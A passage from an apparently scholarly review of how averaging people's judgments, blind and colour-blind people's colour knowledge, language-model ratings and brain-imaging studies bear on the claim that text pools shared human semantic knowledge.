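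The calculation depends on each speaker's own part being unrelated to the others'. Reddit users may share habits that other English speakers lack, and averaging 500 Reddit users would preserve those habits as if everyone had them. The calculation also gives the same result wherever the common part comes from, so it can't be used to decide between the pooling account and its rivals.

### More speakers or more text

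Five hundred users also supply far more text than one does, here at least 1.9 billion words. The gain from pooling them might come from the extra words alone, because what looks specific to one speaker is partly noise from having too little text, which would shrink if the same person wrote more. The rest comes from stable differences in how people use words.

How much extra text from one user helps therefore depends on whether the user's own part is noise or stable difference. Suppose that ten times as much text reduces the noise variance to a tenth. If the own part is all noise, one user with ten times the text would reach a correlation of .85 with the common part, the same as ten users would. If it is half noise and half stable difference, the correlation would reach only .56, and if it is all stable difference, the correlation would stay at .45.

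Johns's corpora, which range from about 4 million to 32 million words per user, are large enough for such a control. One could average the models of eight users who wrote about 4 million words each and compare the result with a model of one user who wrote 32 million. To rule out a benefit from averaging itself, one could also split the long corpus into eight pieces, build a model from each and average those. If the average across eight users still did better, the advantage would have to come from differences between the users, including the topics they write about.

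*The effects of contextual diversity on lexical processing*, a 2025 review, describes the nearest existing control, though it concerns a different task. Johns and Jones used Reddit comments to measure how varied a word's uses are, then used that measure to predict how easily people recognize the word. The measure predicted recognition less well when they used a smaller sample of the comments, so the amount of text mattered.

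Johns and Jones also replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or all of each user's comments with random comments by other users. The more they replaced, the less the measure improved on predictions from word frequency. Replacing comments makes each user's corpus resemble average language, so the loss suggests that individual patterns of usage carry information that average language lacks. But they designed the measure to pick up such patterns, and recognizing a word is a different task from judging which words it resembles.

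The result also doesn't transfer directly to ordinary word embeddings. If a researcher merges all the comments into one corpus and counts neighbours within each comment, swapping comments between users leaves every count unchanged. Diverse speakers can improve such a model only by writing different things. Merging also gives more weight to people who write more. If Johns had merged the comments instead of combining separate models, the most prolific user would have counted for more than eight times as much as the least prolific.

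### When nobody resembles the average

Averaging can also produce a structure that nobody has. To simplify the disagreement about seals, suppose half of a population sorts four animals strictly by kind and the other half strictly by habitat. The numbers are distances.

| Pair | By kind | By habitat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| seal–dog | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| penguin–robin | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| seal–penguin | 9 | 1 | 5 |
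| dog–robin | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| seal–robin | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| penguin–dog | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The average describes a speaker who gives kind and habitat equal weight, though no actual speaker does. The two camps correlate at −.5 with each other, but each correlates at .5 with the average. If the camps were exact opposites, so that any pair one camp rated 1 the other rated 9, every pair would average 5 and the averaged ratings would show no structure.

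In a large population of this kind, half the pairs of people correlate at 1 and half at −.5, so two people picked at random correlate at .25 on average. The formula then correctly predicts that each person correlates with the overall average at √.25, or .5. A researcher with only these figures might conclude that everyone shares a common core with some personal variation around it. The researcher would have to look at the individual matrices to find the camps.

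#### Maps of averaged judgments

Psychologists have known about a related problem since the 1990s. Multidimensional scaling turns similarity judgments into a map in which the distances between items match their judged dissimilarities as closely as possible. *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling* (Ashby, Maddox and Lee, 1994) showed that when the judgments are averaged across people, a good fit does not show that those people represent the items in a space like the map. A standard scaling model will probably fit the averages well whatever the individuals' data look like, and it can do so even when it fits none of the individuals.

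Averaging speakers' judgments can produce a map even when no single speaker's judgments fit one. Suppose Ann puts *seal* and *whale* at distance 1, *whale* and *shark* at 1, and *seal* and *shark* at 9. No map can show these distances, because the route from seal to shark through whale would be only 2 long, and a direct line can't be longer than a detour. Ben and Cara also give two 1s and a 9, but the 9 falls on a different pair for each of the three people. None of their individual judgments fit a map, yet the average distance for every pair is 3.67, which gives an equilateral triangle.

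Averaging can also hide how people combine dimensions. Ashby and colleagues simulated noisy judgments based on one rule for measuring distance and found that a different rule could fit the averaged judgments better. *Avoiding the dangers of averaging across subjects when using multidimensional scaling* proposes choosing between maps with a Bayesian measure that weighs a map's fit against its number of dimensions and other factors.

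Word embeddings are also spaces, so averaging may make human judgments look more like embeddings than any one person's judgments do. This effect can't explain the whole match, however. Averaging makes it easier to find some map that fits the judgments, but a text model provides one particular map, built without them, and there is no reason averaging alone should bring the judgments closer to that map. Averaging is a greater concern for vectors that researchers fit to pooled choices, such as those from the THINGS odd-one-out task.

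#### Scaling individual differences

A remedy is to fit everyone at once while letting people differ. Individual-differences scaling, or INDSCAL, assumes that all the participants share the same dimensions but give them different weights. The distance between items i and j for person k is

d_ijk = √( Σ_t w_kt (x_it − x_jt)² )

where x_it is the position of item i on dimension t, and w_kt is the weight that person k gives to that dimension. The analysis takes one dissimilarity matrix per person and produces two tables, one of item positions and one of personal weights.

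The four animals differ on two dimensions, kind (0 for mammals, 1 for birds) and habitat (0 for sea, 1 for land). People who sort by kind get a weight of 81 for kind and 1 for habitat. For them, the distance from *seal* to *dog* is √1 = 1, to *penguin* √81 = 9, and to *robin* √82, or about 9.06. Swapping the weights gives the distances for people who sort by habitat. The table of weights shows both groups, and the dimensions they share can still be compared with a text model.

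INDSCAL doesn't help if people use entirely different dimensions. Someone who groups animals by how frightening they are needs a third dimension, on which everyone else may have a weight of zero. If many people each need their own dimension, the space is no longer meaningfully shared. The method also requires a matrix from every participant, which the THINGS collection can't provide.

Averages can mislead about processes as well as structures. Griffiths and Tenenbaum found that groups of people collectively made near-optimal probability judgments about everyday events. According to *Modeling Individual Differences in Children's Information Integration During Pragmatic Word Learning*, Mozer and colleagues replied that individuals using much simpler strategies could produce such a pattern. Similarly, for collective predictive coding, even if a community's language looked like the result of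 careful joint inference, that would not show that its speakers follow the rules of the naming game.

### How many people a language model is worth

If language models pool the judgments of many writers, one can ask how large a group of people it takes to do as well. Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, called this the "number needed to beat" and measured it for a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Trott recruited new participants to rate items that already had published average ratings, then averaged the new ratings over random groups of one, two, three and so on. The number needed to beat was the size of the smallest group whose average correlated with the published ratings significantly better than GPT-4's answers did.

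| What people rated | GPT-4's correlation | Average individual's correlation | Number needed to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How concrete a word is in context, as in "bow (ship)" | .80 | .67 | 3 |
| How related a word's meanings are in two sentences, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb" | .80 | .78 | 2 |
| How pleasant a word is in context | .75 | .55 | 11 |
| How much a word sounds or looks like what it means | .595 | .37 | 5 to 8, depending on the statistic |

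GPT-4 did better than a typical individual on all four sets of ratings, but a small group was usually enough to beat it. The model probably hadn't memorized the answers, because the last set appeared in 2023, after its training data ended in September 2021, and Trott's earlier tests on the others found no sign of contamination.

The number of people whose pooled ratings are needed to beat a model depends on how well those people agree with each other, as well as on the model. Suppose a model correlates at .85 with the part of the ratings that people share. If any two people's ratings correlate at .6, pooling two people is enough to beat the model, but if they correlate at .2, it takes eleven. This helps explain why the number was smallest for relatedness, where individuals' ratings were already close to the published average. A figure of 2 doesn't mean that GPT-4 reflects the pooled knowledge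 of only two people.

The figure of 11 for pleasantness is the least certain. Given how well individuals did, three or four people should have been enough according to the formula. After exclusions, each list of words had only about eight raters on average, so the result for groups of 11 comes from the few lists that had more. With another common type of correlation, no group that Trott tested was large enough to beat GPT-4. The new raters may also have differed from the original ones in some shared way, which averaging would not remove.

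In all four cases, combining people's ratings with the model's worked better than using a small group of people alone. Adding GPT-4's ratings improved the average of any group smaller than six. For this to happen, the model's errors must be partly independent of people's errors, much as a new participant's would be. Trott points out that when a population contains distinct groups, its average may not be worth estimating, however many people it represents.

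### One respondent or a whole population

GPT-4 is now an old model. Besides people's average rating, a model might also reproduce how widely they agree. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, tested 35 models for both, using 4,407 statements such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up". They compared the models with 2,046 people, who each judged 50 statements. For every statement, people and models were asked whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would.

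In the first test, each model counted as one more respondent. Its score combined how often it agreed with the human majority and how often it predicted the majority correctly. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3%, which was better than 64.5% of the people did. But 25 of the 35 models scored below the human median. The comparison slightly favours people, because their answers help determine the majority. Nguyen and colleagues got similar results with a scoring method that corrects for this.

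In the second test, Nguyen and colleagues treated each model as an imaginary population. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 90%, they counted 90% of its population as saying yes. They then scored each statement by how close a population came to unanimity and how well its members predicted the majority view. For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed and 21 thought others would, which gave a score of 83%. In GPT-3.5's imaginary population, 95% agreed but only 40% expected others to, which gave a score of 60%.

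Across all the statements, the best models' scores correlated with the human scores at .41 to .43, and GPT-4o's at only .13. Two random halves of the human sample correlated with each other at .60. Comparing the models' correlations with that figure makes the models look better than they are, because their scores were correlated with scores from the full sample, which contain less noise than scores from half of it. If two halves correlate at .60, a perfect predictor could reach about .87 with the full sample.

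Nguyen and colleagues suggest that later training is partly responsible, because it pushes many models toward probabilities near 0 or 1, which removes the variation between imaginary people. Ogg and colleagues similarly found that repeated runs of GPT-5-mini gave almost identical ratings. But extreme answers can't be the whole explanation, because Mixtral-8x7B's scores also clustered near 0 and 100%, and it was among the three best models in this test. Flan-T5-XXL, a much older and smaller instruction-tuned model, was also among the top three.

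Although the models all learned from the writing of millions of people, they also captured different parts of the human pattern. The best single model accounted for 17% of the variation in how widely people agreed on the statements, while a weighted combination of all 35 models accounted for 36% on statements not used in the fitting.

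## Colour and other sensory knowledge without the sense

Whatever someone blind from birth knows about yellow must have come from other people's words, the other senses or reasoning. Sighted people learn from sight and language at the same time, so researchers can't easily tell what they learned from each. People who lack a sense, and models trained only on text, therefore provide a natural experiment on how much sensory knowledge a language transmits.

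The experiment works only if blind and sighted people hear roughly the same language, and they seem to. Campbell and colleagues used day-long recordings from the homes of blind and sighted children and found that the speech was largely similar, even for purely visual words.

A bigger problem is that blind people may learn what some visual words mean through their other senses. In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) found that people born blind distinguish *peek* from *stare* and *blaze* from *glow* much as sighted people do. The two groups' similarity judgments for words such as *twinkle* and *flare* correlated at .90. But Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, point out that these judgments depend mostly on intensity and stability, which a blind person can experience through hearing. They consider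 colour a better test because no other sense provides it.

### Colours arranged from their names

In 1978 Gloria Marmor gave blind adults 36 cards, each with a pair of colour words such as *green* and *gold*, and asked them to rank the pairs by similarity (*Describing a Visual World Without Vision*, The American Scholar). Shepard and Cooper reported in 1992 that blind participants separated warm colours from cool ones. Saysani, Corballis and Corballis collected further similarity judgments in 2018. For some blind people, multidimensional scaling of their judgments arranges the colours roughly as they appear on the colour wheel.

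The colour wheel reflects human eyes and not the physical spectrum, so a blind person who puts red close to violet has learned something about how sighted people see. However, a few explicit statements, such as "purple is a mixture of red and blue", might be enough to teach this, so the result doesn't show that anyone learned the wheel from patterns of word use.

In 2021, Saysani and colleagues tested looser associations by asking 12 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to rate nine colour words on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and calm to angry. Some blind participants gave ratings very similar to those of the sighted, but others didn't. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement within each group, was .35 for the blind participants and .49 for the sighted.

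Van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021), in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, compared these ratings with word embeddings. They used a version of semantic projection to find each colour's position on a line from *cold* to *hot* and on the other 16 lines. With embeddings trained on fiction, a position one standard deviation higher predicted ratings .68 standard deviations higher among sighted people and .46 higher among blind people. These figures fell only to .58 and .37 when the researchers controlled for obvious pairs such as *unripe* and *green*.

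Text predicted the sighted participants' associations better than the blind participants', even though blind people depend on language more. Part of the reason may be that the blind participants agreed less with each other, which leaves less for any single measure to predict. The pooling account also predicts this pattern. Sighted people wrote nearly all of the text, so it should match their associations best, and blind readers would recover those associations with some loss.

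Embeddings trained on fiction worked better than those trained on a web corpus about ten times as large, perhaps because novels contain many idioms such as "green with jealousy" and "blue with cold". Yet among 100 students, the responses of those who read more fiction were no closer to the fiction embeddings than those of the rest.

To find out which sentences the associations came from, van Paridon and colleagues retrained the embeddings on altered versions of the fiction corpus. Removing every sentence that contained both a colour word and an adjective from the scales made no real difference to how well the embeddings predicted the ratings. They then asked students to name things that fit both a colour and an adjective, such as something red and fast, and removed every sentence containing one of the 242 most common answers. This made the embeddings much worse at predicting the ratings.

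*Yellow* and *ripe* may therefore be connected mainly through words such as *banana*, even if few writers call yellow a ripe colour. The researchers didn't check how much removing the same amount of text at random would worsen the predictions, so some of the drop may come from having less text.

### Colour-blind people

Red-green colour blindness, which affects about 8% of men of European descent, is a milder version of the same experiment. Colour-blind people confuse certain colours, such as red and brown, but grow up with the same colour words as everyone else. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* (Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier studies in which colour-blind people arranged either colour words or patches of colour. They arranged the words along three axes (red–green, blue–yellow and dark–light), but the red–green axis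 collapsed when they arranged the patches.

Colour-blind people thus seem to have two similarity structures for colour, one for the words and another for what they see. This is a problem for the claim that word statistics match an individual's representations. A colour-blind novelist could write about red and brown exactly as other novelists do, and a model trained on that novelist's books would recover the language community's similarity structure for colour, not the one in the novelist's vision.

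Jonauskaite and colleagues asked 64 colour-blind men and 66 other men which of 20 emotions they associated with 12 colours. The two groups' associations correlated at .82 for colour words and .80 for colour patches. The severity of colour blindness made no difference. The patches were the best examples of each colour, and colour-blind people can often name such patches, so the colour-blind men could have chosen emotions they associated with the names. But they were less consistent between words and patches than the other men, which suggests that seeing the colours contributes a little.

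Kawakita, Tsuchiya, Oizumi and colleagues tested more directly what people see. They collected similarity judgments of 93 colours from about 700 people and compared groups by unsupervised alignment, which matches colours across groups using only the similarities within each group. The method correctly aligned groups of people with typical colour vision with each other, but could not align them with colour-blind people.

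The successful matches show that human colour similarity is lopsided enough for the method to have a good chance of detecting an inverted spectrum. But the judgments were pooled across people, because 93 colours make 4,278 pairs, so the result doesn't show that any two individuals would align equally well.

The similarity structures of colour-blind people and people with typical colour vision did not match, which bears on the rival view that language shapes minds. The groups share a vocabulary, so their structures should have matched if colour words determined how similar colours look. Differences in their eyes evidently had more effect than the shared words.

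### The appearance of animals

Knowing how colours relate to each other is different from knowing what colour things are. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested what people know about the colour, shape, size and texture of animals. They compared 20 people blind from birth with 20 sighted people of similar age and education, and used another 35 sighted people as a reference in some tasks. In the main task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles, once by shape, once by skin texture and once by colour. The blind participants' cards were in Braille.

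| | Shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind group with sighted group | .81 | .77 | .35 |
| Sighted individual with sighted group | .60 | .74 | .53 |
| Blind individual with sighted group | .46 | .44 | .12 |
| How easily sighted people put it into words | .11 | .17 | .47 |

The first three rows are correlations between similarity matrices. The last row is an index that is higher when sighted people describe their piles in few words and use the same words as each other. Sighted people grouped polar bears, sheep and swans as white, and pigs and flamingos as pink. The blind group's piles showed no such colour groups.

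This is surprising because colour was the easiest dimension to describe. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, they should have known colours best and shapes worst. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer appearance from the kind of animal and where it lives. Knowing that robins are birds lets someone infer that they have feathers and wings, but not that a robin's breast is red.

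Blind people seem to infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is, and the best evidence is where their answers differ from those of sighted people. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich differed most in shape from the other two, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, but 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half the blind participants thought hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. More than half thought sharks have scales, while most sighted participants chose skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are fine and hard to see.

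Blind participants also agreed less with the sighted group about diet, which isn't visual. Sighted individuals' sortings of the animals by diet correlated with the sighted group's at .57, while blind individuals' sortings correlated with it at .36. Blind participants also rated the animals as less familiar. They may know less about wild animals in general, so missing visual knowledge may not explain all of the gap in the table.

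Blind and sighted people differ most on details within a category. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only the sighted systematically ranked bears above cows. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (2025) found a similar pattern in similarity judgments. The two groups agreed least about birds, which blind participants tended to rate as more alike. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), blind participants listed fewer perceptual features of animals than sighted participants did.

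Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill found in 2007 that most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables. But even blind participants who knew, for example, that bananas are yellow used colour less than sighted participants did when judging which fruits and vegetables were similar.

### Association or inference

In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* (2019), Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan replied that Kim and colleagues had dismissed language too quickly. They showed that word embeddings correlate with how both blind and sighted people sorted animals, more for shape than for colour. The embeddings also contained much of the animals' taxonomy, so even someone who infers that an animal has feathers because it is a bird may have learned that it is a bird from patterns of word use. For the visual verbs, the embeddings correlated at .59 with sighted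 people's judgments and .63 with blind people's.

In their *Reply to Lewis et al.* (2019), Bedny's group answered that they had never denied that language is a source of this knowledge. They argued that people use language to learn what kind of thing an animal is, and then infer its appearance from that. Blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than either group agreed with the embeddings, which also made errors that no person made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish. This is a good argument against simple embeddings as a model of blind people's knowledge, but a weaker one against learning from text in general, because later language models answer questions about appearance far better.

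In another exchange, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) concluded that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. This would explain the poor colour sorting without appealing to inference, and it fits reporting bias, since few people mention that a polar bear is white. Kim and colleagues replied that the case illustrates how much human learning from language differs from tracking which words occur together.

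Kim, Aheimer and colleagues found that blind and sighted people share some knowledge of colour. People born blind understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why, according to the National Eye Institute's (2021) summary of the study. They also thought two stop signs were more likely to match than two cars, because a stop sign's colour matters to its function. Yet only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow, while all the sighted participants did. Blind and sighted people also made similar inferences about the colours of invented objects, which can't have come from remembered word associations because nobody had written about those objects.

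In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues tested whether blind people also use an object's purpose to infer how colourful it is. They asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects were paired by shape, such as fruit sweets with mild painkillers, but having many colours suited the purpose of only one object in each pair.

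Blind individuals' estimates correlated at .59 with the average estimates of a sighted reference group, compared with .72 for other sighted individuals. Separate raters judged how much having many colours would help each object's function, and their ratings predicted the blind group's estimates (.82) about as well as the sighted group's (.84). The two groups explained their estimates differently. For example, a sighted person might say that the fairy-tale books at home are colourful, while a blind person said that colours grab a child's attention.

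These explanations support the inference account, but people can invent a reason after choosing an answer. GPT-4 gave more colours to the same type of object as people did, and by about the same margin. Within pairs, its estimates correlated at .60 with those of blind people but only at a non-significant .23 with those of sighted people. Hauptman and colleagues take this as a sign that blind people and the model learn in partly different ways. But one would expect the two to resemble each other if both learned about colourfulness from language, and with 30 pairs none of these correlations is precise.

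Some evidence suggests that blind people rely more on word associations than sighted people do. In *Embodied language of emotions*, people judged which emotions go with which parts of the body. A model based on Italian text correlated at .38 with the judgments of people born blind and .29 with those of the sighted, a significant difference. All the groups' judgments correlated with each other at .79 or above, so the model captured only a small part of what they shared.

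The two accounts are closer than they appear in the exchange of letters. In van Paridon and colleagues' embeddings, *yellow* and *ripe* seem to be connected through the things they describe, which already goes beyond counting which words occur together. A language model that has learned how function relates to colour could also answer questions about new objects. The accounts differ on whether blind people have an understanding of causes that they can apply to anything, or a store of associations that happens to give the same answers. The results with invented objects favour understanding, at least for people, but don't show that a text model must lack it.

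### Touch and the other senses

Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, asked whether losing one sense gives the others a larger role in word meaning. Seventeen people who lost their sight at birth or in early childhood and 17 matched sighted people, all native Dutch speakers, rated 100 nouns from 0 to 5. The ratings measured how strongly people experience each thing by sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body.

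The blind participants gave higher ratings for touch, averaging 3.35 compared with 2.74 for the sighted. The difference appeared for food, instruments, fabrics and other tactile objects, and even things known for their smell. It did not appear for animals, which makes sense because few people have handled animals such as alligators or storks. Ratings for sight did not differ significantly (4.09 for the blind and 4.36 for the sighted).

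The averages aren't enough to establish Speed and colleagues' conclusion that a lack of visual experience doesn't affect the visual content of concepts. Two groups can agree that things are highly visual while disagreeing about which are more visual than others. Across the nouns, blind and sighted people's ratings correlated at only .55 for sight, the lowest of the six senses, compared with .93 for touch and .94 for smell. Blind people rated perfume as less visual than sighted people did, and satin as more visual.

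The question also asked what "people" experience, not what the participant experiences, so a blind person can answer it from knowledge of sighted people. In a study of people who became deaf early in life, the question was about "you", and the deaf participants gave lower ratings for hearing than participants who could hear.

### Language models and colour

Kawakita and colleagues also ran their alignment on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's colour similarities aligned very well with those of people with typical vision, and GPT-3.5's aligned less well. Both models are now obsolete, but the result showed that a language model can produce the detailed structure of human colour similarity, not only a division into warm and cool colours.

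It is less clear how much of that structure came from ordinary writing. A text model can receive a colour only as a name or a code, and the standard codes on web pages list amounts of red, green and blue, so they already contain some of the geometry. GPT-4 may also have been trained on images. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained only on text, but Xu, Peng and colleagues counted GPT-4 among the models trained on images.

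Text models have since become better than blind people at the arbitrary facts about colour. Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4 correctly calls aardvarks brown and axolotls pink. Citing *Learning about color from language* (2025), the later paper by Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, they add that smaller models sometimes fail and can be misled by reporting bias into calling bananas green. Blind people don't make that mistake. The colours of animals can therefore be learned from text, but this may take far more reading than any person can do.

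Models can also estimate which colours people associate with which ideas. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (2026), Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss asked GPT-4 to rate how strongly concepts go with each of 71 colours. According to the Schloss Lab's *New Publication* announcement, its ratings correlated strongly with human ones and outperformed earlier image-based methods. Colour metaphors are harder for models. Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?* reports that ChatGPT gave consistent colour associations but failed more often on unfamiliar phrases, such as a meeting that made someone burgundy. People with hands-on experience with colour seemed to understand colour language more deeply.

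Adding images to a model's training doesn't guarantee human colour structure either. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had several models that take both pictures and text rate the similarity of 360 photographs of rocks. They turned the ratings into eight-dimensional maps and rotated these to fit human dimensions such as lightness and grain size. The models' maps correlated above .9 with people's on lightness. The red–green dimension was the hardest, with Qwen2.5-VL reaching .75 and GPT-4o only .32. An image classifier scored .009, although it was trained on colour photographs.

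GPT-4o's score rose to .80 when its map had ten dimensions instead of eight. The model had the information, but it influenced the model's overall judgments too little to appear in eight dimensions. Similarly, some blind people know that bananas are yellow but don't sort by colour.

The maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 were also better than a map based on human similarity ratings at predicting how people classify rocks. The human map was noisy because most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, and the models' ratings may have been closer to the average that many people would have given. The result need not mean that the models understand human perception better than humans do.

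### How much gets through

Based on squared correlations, the blind and sighted groups share 66% of the variation for animal shape, 59% for texture and 12% for colour. These figures include whatever blind people learned by touch or worked out for themselves, so language alone may account for less. The figures also describe groups, and one blind person's colour sorting correlated with the sighted group's at only .12.

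Lupyan and colleagues (2026) argue that a powerful enough learner exposed to language acquires a compressed model of the world. For a human learner, the compression seems to preserve facts that can be inferred from other facts, such as that a bird has feathers or that a children's book has a bright cover. It also preserves the relations among colours, which people discuss often and which form a small, regular system. It loses isolated facts and fine differences within a category. Large models recover many of the isolated facts, so the loss is partly due to limits on how much a person can read and remember, not only to gaps in what people write down.

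The colour wheel is the most useful of these findings for the pooling account. The circular arrangement of colours comes from sighted people's eyes rather than from the physics of light, yet some blind people have learned it, so at least part of it must have passed from sighted speakers into their language. Colour-blind people show a limit of this process, because they can learn how their community relates colour words to one another but still see the colours themselves as related differently.

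## Comparisons with brain activity

When people judge how similar two things are, their answers may reflect what they have learned to say, as they do when colour-blind people compare colour words. Brain recordings don't rely on an answer, and researchers can make them while someone listens to a story.

The main drawback of measuring brain activity is noise. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, a single reading for a word is so unreliable that researchers show the word repeatedly. Carota, Nili and colleagues (2023), in *Experientially-grounded and distributional semantic vectors uncover dissociable representations of conceptual categories*, showed 96 words six times each, which took about 36 minutes per person without the filler trials. Scanning is also expensive, so studies typically have a few dozen participants.

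Noise also makes it hard to tell whether two people differ. Suppose Ann is scanned twice, a week apart, and the two dissimilarity matrices from one brain region correlate at only .1. If Ben's matrices are no more reliable, Ann's would correlate with his at about .1 even if both people had exactly the same underlying structure. To show that people differ, researchers have to scan each person at least twice and find that the person's own matrices match each other better than they match anyone else's.

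### A person's brain and that person's judgments

Charest, Kievit and colleagues (2014), in *Unique semantic space in the brain of each beholder predicts perceived similarity*, scanned people on two separate days while they viewed pictures of objects, some unfamiliar and some personally meaningful to them. Each person's dissimilarity matrix was stable across the days and differed from other people's, both in early visual cortex, which responds to simple features such as edges, and in inferior temporal cortex. The matrices from inferior temporal cortex also predicted how dissimilar people judged the objects to be.

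That prediction could succeed just because everyone's brain and judgments share the same structure. To rule this out, each person's brain matrix is also compared with other people's judgments. Suppose Ann's brain matrix correlates at .20 with her own judgments and at .15, on average, with other people's. The .15 reflects what people share, and the extra .05 is evidence of structure particular to Ann in both her brain and her judgments. Charest and colleagues found that activity in inferior temporal cortex predicted the individual part of people's judgments when the objects were personally meaningful. Such objects are a favourable case, since people have memories of them that nobody else has.

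*Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities* (2022), a follow-up with 23 people, found the effect for members of ordinary categories. Activity in perirhinal cortex and a neighbouring area, which lie further along the visual pathway, predicted a person's own similarity judgments better than it predicted other people's. Activity in earlier visual regions tracked the average judgments but not individual differences. People's judgments differed most often when the objects were very similar.

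The similarity judgments also reflected more than how each participant tended to use the rating scale. Participants were slower and made more errors when telling apart pictures they had rated as similar, and their own ratings predicted their speed and accuracy better than other people's ratings did.

Both studies used pictures, whereas *Neural representations of concreteness and concrete concepts are specific to the individual* (Botch and Finn, 2024) used brain recordings of 45 people listening to four stories, about 43 minutes in all. For each listener and story, Botch and Finn estimated how activity in each brain region changed with the concreteness of the words. They then tried to identify a listener in one story from the patterns in another, and succeeded 16.5% of the time on average across regions, compared with 2.2% for guessing.

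However, patterns that followed the loudness of the recording identified listeners even better, at 22.1%. Listeners presumably didn't each attach a private meaning to loudness, so some of what makes a brain pattern individual probably comes from anatomy or blood supply. Dissimilarity matrices are less vulnerable to this problem because they compare patterns within each brain before comparing people.

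Anatomy is unlikely to explain all of the variation in brain patterns between people. In *High-dimensional structure underlying individual differences in naturalistic visual experience* (2025), differences between film viewers' brain patterns predicted differences in what they remembered.

### Whether abstract words divide people

Wang and Bi (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, compared how 20 adults represent 90 words, using their ratings of how the words relate and the brain activity each word evoked. The more abstract a word was, the more people differed on both measures. One plausible reason is that people can learn the word *dog* by pointing at the same dog, but have to learn a word such as *mercy* largely from what others say.

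Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness*, found that brain activity was more similar across people for abstract nouns than for concrete ones in the default mode network, a set of regions that many researchers associate with memory and thinking about others. They scanned people who were rating the familiarity of nouns, 806 in total, in three experiments with 44, 44 and 23 participants. For each noun, they measured how well the pattern of activity agreed across people. In the default mode network, this agreement correlated with concreteness at −.65, −.46 and −.38. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for word frequency, length and the age at which people learn the word.

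Mazurchuk and colleagues suggest that abstract words depend on social and emotional experience as well as language. But people can show similar brain activity for a noun without relating it to other nouns in the same way. If *mercy*, *law* and *duty* all evoked much the same social and emotional activity in everyone, each would score high on agreement even if people organized the three quite differently.

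Botch and Finn's results suggest another explanation for Wang and Bi's finding. When Botch and Finn analysed the most concrete and the most abstract nouns separately, they identified the right listener 14% of the time from the patterns for concrete nouns and 6.4% of the time from those for abstract nouns. The patterns for abstract nouns also varied more from story to story within the same person. Some of the disagreement between people about abstract words may therefore come from inconsistency within each person.

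The answer may also depend on the brain region. *Dependence on Linguistic and Sensory Experience Predicts Individual Differences of Word Representation* (Song, Wang and Cai, 2024) found that words learned mainly through language varied more between people in sensory areas, while words learned mainly through the senses varied more in language areas. *Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain* mapped hundreds of concepts in 24 people who listened to stories, and found that they differed most in regions that represent social information. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that social content makes abstract nouns more uniform. The evidence for stable individual differences is good, but it doesn't show that abstract words are their main source.

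### Experience or word statistics

Researchers have proposed two kinds of model for the semantic patterns people share. Experiential models describe a word by ratings of what people see, feel and do in connection with it, while distributional models use word embeddings. According to Carota and colleagues, Fernandino and colleagues found in 2022 that experiential models matched the brain's semantic patterns better than distributional models did, both in regions devoted to one sense or to movement and in regions that combine information from several of these sources.

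The two kinds of model are hard to separate because they correlate with each other. Peaches and plums feel and taste alike, and people also write about them in similar sentences. Partial correlation estimates how well one model matches the brain once the other is held constant:

r(B, E given T) = (r_BE − r_BT × r_ET) / √((1 − r_BT²)(1 − r_ET²))

Suppose we have three lists of distances, one from the brain, one from an experiential model and one from a text model. The brain list correlates at .30 with the experiential list and at .24 with the text list, and the two models' lists correlate at .80 with each other. With text held constant, the correlation between brain and experience is .19. With experience held constant, the correlation between brain and text is 0, because .24 − .30 × .80 = 0. In this example, the text model matches the brain only through what it shares with the experiential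 model.

*A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex* gives a real example in which activity in one visual region reflected both the appearance and the meaning of words. The distances between words in that region correlated at .16 with differences in the words' appearance and at .16 with differences in their meaning. The partial correlations were .13 for appearance and .17 for meaning, so each model still correlated with the region's activity after controlling for the other.

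Partial correlation works properly only if the model held constant is accurate. If the experience ratings are noisy, the calculation removes only some of the effect of experience, and the rest looks like a separate contribution from text. A partial correlation of zero for text would not count against the pooling account either, because if speakers write from experience, their text should match brain activity through that experience.

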